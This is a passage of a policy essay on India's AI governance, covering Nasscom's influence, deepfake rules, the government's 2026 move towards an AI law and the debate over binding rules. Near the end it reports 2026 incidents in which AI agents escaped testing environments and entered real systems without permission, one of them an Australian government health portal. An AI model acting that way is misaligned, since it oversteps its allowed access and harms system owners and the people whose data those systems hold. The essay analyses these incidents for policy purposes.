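There is good evidence that people close to Nasscom took part in the drafting, though this does not settle whether Nasscom brought about the match. The Guidelines name eleven people on the drafting committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. One is Debjani Ghosh, by then a fellow at NITI Aayog. She had also sat on the subcommittee behind the January draft, and was Nasscom's president when that subcommittee started work. In March 2025, Nasscom complained that this draft, which its own former president had helped to write, was out of date.

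Other committee members had links to voluntary governance. Abhishek Singh of MeitY had written the foreword to Nasscom's Playbook, and Amlan Mohanty had written the IIT Madras paper on self-regulation, which the committee cited. The committee also included a partner at a law firm, a co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT and several officials, but no member was listed as affiliated with Nasscom. The committee used the Playbook as its example of responsible AI principles and cited a Nasscom survey of AI adoption.

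None of this shows that Nasscom changed the government's mind. Two months before Nasscom issued its generative AI guidelines, Vaishnaw had told Parliament that no law was planned. He also made his own case for a light approach before the AI summit India hosted in February 2026, contrasting India with countries that expect a law to ensure safety, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. The seven principles came from the Reserve Bank's committee. The coordinating body and the incident database were already in the January draft, so they cannot have come from Nasscom's March 2025 comments, though they might have come from its earlier submissions or from Ghosh.

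A change between the draft and the final text would be better evidence of Nasscom's influence if Nasscom had requested it and few others had. Nasscom's phrase "real and observable harms" resembles the committee's "real and present harm", which may suggest influence, but many opponents of early regulation use such phrases. Nasscom clearly had access to the government, and it may well have reinforced a view ministers already held.

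### Binding rules on synthetic content

The government was already preparing binding rules on deepfakes when it published the Guidelines. In October 2025 Vaishnaw promised such rules "very soon", NDTV (2025) reported. He insisted that nobody could regulate AI simply by passing a law, and wanted a technical component as well. The government calls this a techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into a system's design. For example, software could attach a label to every image it generates.

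The drafting committee called deepfakes a "growing menace" that required immediate action. It suggested that experts from government, industry and universities develop standards for identifying AI-generated content, and that the Governance Group consider further legal measures if necessary. It also warned that malicious users can get around watermarks and that tracing content may threaten privacy.

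In February 2026, MeitY amended the rules under the IT Act without waiting for those standards. Besides the duties on labelling and traceability, platforms must now remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Later that month, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, listed the new rules among the foundations of India's AI policy. So the policy was no longer voluntary, at least for synthetic content.

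These rules partly follow Nasscom's approach. Officials amended rules under an existing statute to address a harm that people had already suffered, as Nasscom recommends. Nasscom's 2024 workshop for officials had covered the technical methods, but under the rules platforms can no longer decide for themselves whether to use them.

### The move towards a law in 2026

For a while the government kept to the committee's position on a general law. On 19 December 2025 it told the upper house that it could rely on existing laws and sectoral regulators, and that a law covering all sectors was unnecessary at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). In April 2026 the government set up the coordinating body, called the AI Governance and Economic Group, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026).

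By June, Vaishnaw had changed his mind. According to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook*, he saw "a requirement for a new law", as Parliament had passed the IT Act in 2000, when AI was very different. On 9 July S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary who had written the foreword to the Guidelines, said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation.

Two court cases that summer, described by Nadkarni, between them supported both views of existing law. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. It found, at this preliminary stage, that an exception in the Copyright Act covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's work for training. The drafting committee had doubted that the exception went that far. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a government minister and his family,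 but the judges asked why platforms had no effective process for dealing with clearly abusive material, leaving victims to go to court.

The law also left unclear whether chatbots count as intermediaries, and so qualify for legal immunity. Asked about this in Parliament, a junior IT minister replied that it depended on the service and on what the AI system did. The drafting committee had recommended amending the IT Act to clarify the point, but nine months later companies and users still had no general answer.

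At the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI on 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw said the time had come for a regulatory framework and that MeitY would publish a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express lists the paper's intended subjects as safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders and skills. Vaishnaw repeated that law alone would not be enough and said industry had to take "the primary responsibility". Aryan reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026) that industry would also have a large role in carrying out the regulations. These points were close to Nasscom's position.

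Another part of the plan resembles the list of prequalified suppliers that Nasscom and DSCI opposed in 2022. Vaishnaw said the government would select a panel of firms and start-ups, which could then bid to supply AI to its departments. Start-ups that weren't selected could not bid.

On 23 October Vaishnaw was more explicit, saying that AI's risks had crossed a threshold and that a law was now needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He based this on risk, the condition that Nasscom had left out of its quotation a year earlier. EconoTimes notes that he did not say what had prompted the change or set out draft obligations for the sectors he named, which included banking and insurance.

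The government has departed from Nasscom's timetable, though perhaps not from all of its ideas. A law could still impose few duties, vary them with risk and leave enforcement to sectoral regulators. Nasscom's position was also changing, since its chairman called voluntary approaches insufficient the same month.

The consultation paper was due by about 7 November. As of 6 December, MeitY had still not released it and cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay somewhat supports Nasscom's point about the pace of change, since the ministry was struggling to finish even a discussion paper.

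## The case for binding rules, and where the two sides part

The digital rights groups that answered MeitY's consultation in early 2025 wanted more enforceable duties than Nasscom did, though most did not ask for a horizontal AI law. They wanted a remedy for people harmed by AI and independent checks on how companies behaved. In October 2026, Nasscom's chairman came to agree with part of this view.

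### Remedies, and who does the checking

The Centre for Internet & Society, a research group, noted that the government's draft assigned responsibilities and liabilities to everyone involved with an AI system, including ordinary users. It asked for the draft to include rights and means of redress too. One of its examples is a person denied health insurance because of a biased AI system. An insurer's voluntary promise of fairness is of little use to that person unless there is a body that can examine the decision and order the insurer to change it.

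The draft proposed a technical secretariat that would bring in experts from industry. The Centre also warned that this risked regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It suggested a cap on the share of industry representatives, full disclosure of experts' affiliations and seats for civil society, and it also wanted audits. But it agreed with Nasscom that India should first map its existing laws and find out whether its current regulators could cope.

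IT for Change, an Indian advocacy group, asked for more duties: baseline commitments for all AI systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, regular evaluations of how a system affects fundamental rights, and a public repository of algorithms. It also wanted to stop companies from using trade secrets to avoid explaining their models. Nasscom's 2023 guidelines, by contrast, let developers keep trade secrets out of their disclosures.

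Access Now, an international group, made milder requests. It wanted transparency commitments to be mandatory for government bodies. It also wanted to require industry groups to consult academics, civil society and other experts when drawing up voluntary commitments, though companies could still have ignored those commitments.

Some officials were uneasy before the draft came out. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a report by a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council that called for "proactive regulatory intervention", and cited another official who thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about AI's risks. After the 2025 Guidelines appeared, Law School Policy Review (2026) accepted that soft law suits a fast-moving technology but called relying on it a potential oversight in a country with a weak record of enforcement and no binding accountability for AI.

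The fullest demand for a law came later, when Pattanaik (2026) argued in *From Guidelines to Law* that India should borrow the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act, learn from Europe's mistakes in applying it, and hold the state to the same standard as business. NASSCOM and DSCI had themselves raised the issue of the government's use of AI in 2022. Industry self-regulation can do little about that use, because a trade association has no authority over the police or a welfare office.

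### The White House accord and Nasscom's chairman

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary pact on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls over their models, dedicated oversight teams, independent audits and board scrutiny. The pact contains no legally enforceable standards and creates no regulator, according to Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent failures because their reputations and businesses were at risk. Nasscom makes a similar claim, that responsible conduct helps sales.

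The news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) then asked people in the Indian industry whether India should do the same. Srikanth Velamakanni, Nasscom's chairman, replied that voluntary approaches are "necessary but woefully insufficient", according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026), which carried the PTI report on 4 October. He said India needed binding rules, including on transparency and incidents. He cited pharmaceuticals and aviation, where he thought strong, technically competent regulators had improved safety and public trust without stopping innovation.

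His reason was that companies are giving more capable models greater access to systems and more freedom to make decisions. He wanted safety to "stay ahead of capability" to prevent catastrophic risks. This is hard to reconcile with Nasscom's praise, eleven months earlier, for guidelines that did not regulate "hypothetical harms", which include any catastrophe that has not happened yet.

It is less clear whether Nasscom has changed its position. Velamakanni is also the chief executive of Fractal, which helped write Nasscom's 2022 resource kit, and PTI gave both titles. Nasscom's institutional line that summer was more cautious. At a June consultation with the UN human rights office, it said the next phase of governance "must be rooted in practical implementation", according to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). That phrase could apply to voluntary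 guidelines or to a statute. Velamakanni does not seem hostile to the industry's interests either. When he became chairman in the spring, his priorities included restoring revenue growth at IT firms, as Rediff's *Nasscom To Focus On AI Integration And Revenue Growth* (2026) reports. His remarks are best read as the view of Nasscom's most senior office-holder rather than as formal policy.

Others PTI interviewed were divided. Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought India could draw on the American pact, and wanted a commitment to cover testing before release, independent audits, reports of serious problems and named people responsible for risks. Many favoured a mix of voluntary and binding measures, according to Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026).

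### Whether companies comply without penalties

Nasscom's best evidence is its survey, in which executives described their own firms' policies. Nasscom would also need to know how often companies follow a policy when doing so is expensive.

Between January and April 2024, the Centre for Internet & Society surveyed people who work with AI in Indian healthcare about what their organisations did. Of 171 respondents from technology companies, 64 per cent reported audits or evaluations of privacy and security measures for data, compared with 77 per cent of 162 respondents from healthcare institutions. More than a third of the technology respondents therefore did not report a fairly basic check, in a field that handles highly sensitive data.

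These figures also come from the organisations themselves, and they concern data protection. A hospital might guard its records well and still buy a diagnostic model that misses tumours. The survey also doesn't compare these organisations with companies that faced penalties. Parliament had passed the data protection act by then, but its duties had not taken effect. If the Centre repeats the survey once those duties apply, the change in results might give a rough idea of how much penalties matter.

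Amlan Mohanty's 2025 paper examines what would make self-regulation work, drawing on policy documents, academic work and interviews with more than a dozen anonymous experts. Such interviews can show the range of opinion but cannot measure compliance. The interviewees generally accepted a need for self-regulation but disagreed about high-risk systems, where some would still rely on it and others insisted on binding rules.

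Mohanty is in favour of self-regulation and describes it as a complete approach to risk and more than a stopgap before a law. Even so, he attaches many conditions. He wants:

- a classification of uses by risk, based on Indian data and incidents, to decide where self-regulation is appropriate;
- a government that starts, endorses and encourages voluntary schemes;
- rewards for joining, such as eligibility for public contracts or for funds from the government's AI programme;
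- substitutes for legal enforcement, such as transparency reports, certification, monitoring by competitors and voluntary audits;
- support from public institutions and, in the long run, perhaps industry-led bodies to oversee members in high-risk sectors.

Nasscom's guidance meets few of these conditions by itself. For example, competitors cannot monitor one another without a register of who has adopted it. The 2025 Guidelines would supply some of the missing rewards and pressure, but only if officials carry them out. The condition about public contracts could be powerful, because a company that depends on government work would have little choice about joining. It is debatable whether such a company would still be joining freely, as Mohanty's definition requires.

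Nasscom's best reply is that a law without enforcement works no better than voluntary rules. A new AI act would face the same weak enforcement that critics point to in India. Large software exporters also face pressure from foreign clients, who can ask for proof of good practice and take their business elsewhere. This pressure is weaker on a small start-up that sells a loan assistant to one Indian bank, whose borrowers did not choose the start-up and probably don't know its name.

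### Whether binding rules slow innovation

Nasscom has not quantified the compliance burden it fears, and the Centre for Internet & Society and Access Now did not estimate what their proposals would cost. The available evidence on compliance costs is therefore mostly the opinion of people with an interest in the answer.

Abhishek Singh, then head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, feared that early regulation would give large technology companies an advantage over India's own start-ups and researchers, according to The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI* (2025). Paul Emmanuel, whose company makes AI reporting tools for marketers, told DW that a light-touch approach would help local businesses compete globally. Sandip Patel, the head of IBM in India and South Asia, said in October 2026 that India was regulating without stifling innovation or investment,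 according to IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026). He was describing a mostly voluntary system, so his praise is not evidence that a binding one would be harmful. On the other side, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict" between innovation and safety, though the White House accord he had just signed imposed no legal duties.

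Singh's worry about large companies is plausible, because a firm with a hundred lawyers can meet a reporting duty more easily than a firm with ten employees. But voluntary rules can also disadvantage Indian firms. Ganesh Gopalan, who co-founded the Indian AI company Gnani.ai, told PTI that global frontier models should face the same rules as Indian ones, since they compete for the same customers. Parliament can impose a duty on a foreign supplier that sells in India, while Nasscom can only invite the supplier to accept one.

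Drugs and aviation, the chairman's two examples, are better evidence that regulation and innovation can coexist than that regulation is a light burden. People still invent drugs and aircraft, but a new drug usually goes through years of clinical trials before approval. A similar delay would be far more disruptive for software that developers update every few weeks. As far as PTI's account shows, Velamakanni did not propose approval before release, and duties to disclose information or report incidents would be much lighter. The strength of the comparison therefore depends heavily on which parts of drug and aviation law India copies.

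India's aviation regulator is also an awkward example. Hindustan Times' *DGCA should be turned independent, with own money and hiring* (2026) reports that the Directorate General of Civil Aviation is short of staff, and that the government is considering a proposal to replace it with an independent authority that would do its own hiring and be funded partly by a levy of ₹15 per passenger. In Prokerala's *India needs independent aviation safety board, DGCA overhaul* (2026), Minoo Wadia, the founding president of the Federation of Indian Pilots, recalled that the regulator's office had no aviators when he joined Air India. He acknowledged some changes since, but still wanted a complete overhaul. Hindustan Times' editorial *More teeth for the aviation regulator* (2026) urged the government to keep regulated companies off the new authority's board, much as the Centre for Internet & Society wanted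 to limit industry's seats in AI governance.

These complaints don't refute Velamakanni, who spoke of strong, technically competent regulators, but they suggest that passing a law is easier than creating such a regulator. An AI regulator would have to hire engineers who could earn more at the companies they inspect.

Nasscom could also answer its chairman with his own examples, drugs and aircraft. Each has a separate regulator with specialist staff and a defined product to examine. These examples support strong sectoral regulators, which Nasscom has backed since 2020, at least as much as they support a horizontal law. Sectoral regulators can also act without waiting for Parliament. The telecom regulator published draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecom systems on 30 October 2026, as *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) describes.

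### Whether existing law reaches the harms

Deepfakes are a useful test because IT for Change named a specific gap and the government has since acted on it. In its 2025 submission, the group suggested that India take inspiration from Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. MeitY's amended labelling rules followed a year later, and an online intermediary that breaks them loses its exemption from liability for what users post, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

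These rules closed much of the gap without a new AI act, but the European rule applies to whoever deploys the system that makes the deepfake, while the Indian one applies to intermediaries. Losing the exemption is also a threat only to companies that have it. Some chatbot services may not count as intermediaries, in which case their makers have no exemption to lose.

The amendment also shows why rights groups do not always want more regulation. Access Now had asked the government not to apply traceability to platforms with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. It argued that the requirement would force these platforms to redesign their systems and leave them unable to offer the privacy people rely on. It preferred better tools for reporting abuse and provenance records that let users check where a file came from.

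Existing law can also prohibit a harm but fail its victims because they cannot prove it happened. Gender discrimination is illegal, for example, but if a model rejects a woman's loan application, she sees only the rejection. To find a pattern, she would need the model's results for many other applicants or some account of how it works, and the lender may claim that both are trade secrets. IT for Change's proposal to limit such claims addresses this problem. Nasscom could accept a narrow version, such as disclosure to a court or a sectoral regulator, and still object to a horizontal law.

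The Internet Governance Project argued that neither a "generic self-regulatory approach" nor a broad AI law would work, because AI is a marketing term for many kinds of computing with little in common. It expected buyers and sellers to settle many questions of liability by contract, as companies already do when they license training data. It wanted other obligations to depend on the application and the harm it could cause. A diagnostic system might go through the same kind of review as a prescription drug, and a navigation system the same review as other aviation technology. High-risk uses may therefore need more state intervention, while private companies could lead in other areas.

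This is a more precise version of Nasscom's case, though a less comfortable one because it includes compulsory review for dangerous products. Its weak point is its reliance on contracts. The bank and the start-up can agree on who pays if the loan assistant misstates a charge, and each has lawyers to read the terms, but the borrower takes no part in that negotiation. The borrower's right to compensation has to come from the bank's own terms, consumer law or a regulator.

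Liability is harder to trace when the system is an agent, software that carries out a series of actions with little supervision, often using several vendors' products. In October 2026, DSCI published a guide to how existing legal doctrines apply in such cases. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a discussion paper meant to help businesses understand who bears the consequences when an agent causes trouble. The guide supports Nasscom's view that old doctrines can apply to new technology. But businesses' need for a guide suggests that the answers are not obvious, and only courts or Parliament can make them binding. Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026) reports that by July even MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, was saying that existing laws had dealt with the first problems but that India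 might need a dedicated AI law.

### Whether to wait for incidents

Nasscom wanted the government to act on harms that people can observe. The Centre for Internet & Society criticised the same idea in the government's draft, which relied on a database of incidents to learn about risk. The Centre pointed out that an incident is already a harm by the time it enters the database, and wanted risk assessments before a system goes into use. In October 2026 Sunil Mittal, the chairman of the telecom company Bharti Airtel, said it would be "foolish" to wait for an accident and proposed a global framework like the one for aviation, according to Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026).

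A policy of waiting also works only if someone notices the harm. CeRAI's *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, from a research centre at IIT Madras, found that India lacked a standard classification of AI risks, which made incident reporting inefficient and unclear. Among the critics, IT for Change wanted mandatory reports of serious incidents, and Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India’s New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* called for reports to be public as well. DSCI wanted reporting to be voluntary and without penalties, with public reports anonymised.

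DSCI's position is reasonable, since a company that expects punishment will hide its mistakes. But mandatory and voluntary reporting can be combined, as they are in aviation. Operators must report accidents and serious incidents, and many countries also let pilots report their own errors in confidence. India could require reports of serious AI incidents and protect companies that volunteer information about near misses.

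The AI agent incidents of 2026 put Nasscom's test into practice. That summer several agents broke out of their testing environments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

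These incidents were real, since the agents entered actual systems without permission. They were observable only in a limited sense, because outsiders depended on the companies to reveal them, which in the Australian case happened about three months late. It is harder to say whether they were harmful enough. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, though he also called the breach "completely unacceptable". Nasscom's phrase "real and observable harms" leaves open how severe the harm must be and whether it must occur in India. The incidents meet the test on an ordinary reading. They probably do not if the test requires serious injury to people in India, but applying that test would mean ignoring a clear warning.

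Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that the incidents had renewed India's debate over binding oversight and independent testing. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) blamed the incidents on unchecked training runs and called for independent checks and tiered rules on access. Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee that wrote the 2025 Guidelines and found no need for a separate law at that stage.

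Nasscom's best answer is that an Indian AI law would not have prevented any of this. American companies built and tested these agents, while most Indian firms build applications on top of other people's models. The IT Act already covers unauthorised access to computers. That answer is stronger against a broad law for every Indian developer than against a narrow duty to test agents and report breaches, which could apply to any company that offers agents in India. The IT Act is also an imperfect fit for these cases, because although it allows claims for compensation, the criminal offence requires a dishonest or fraudulent act. Prosecutors would struggle to show that a company acted dishonestly by setting up a test badly.
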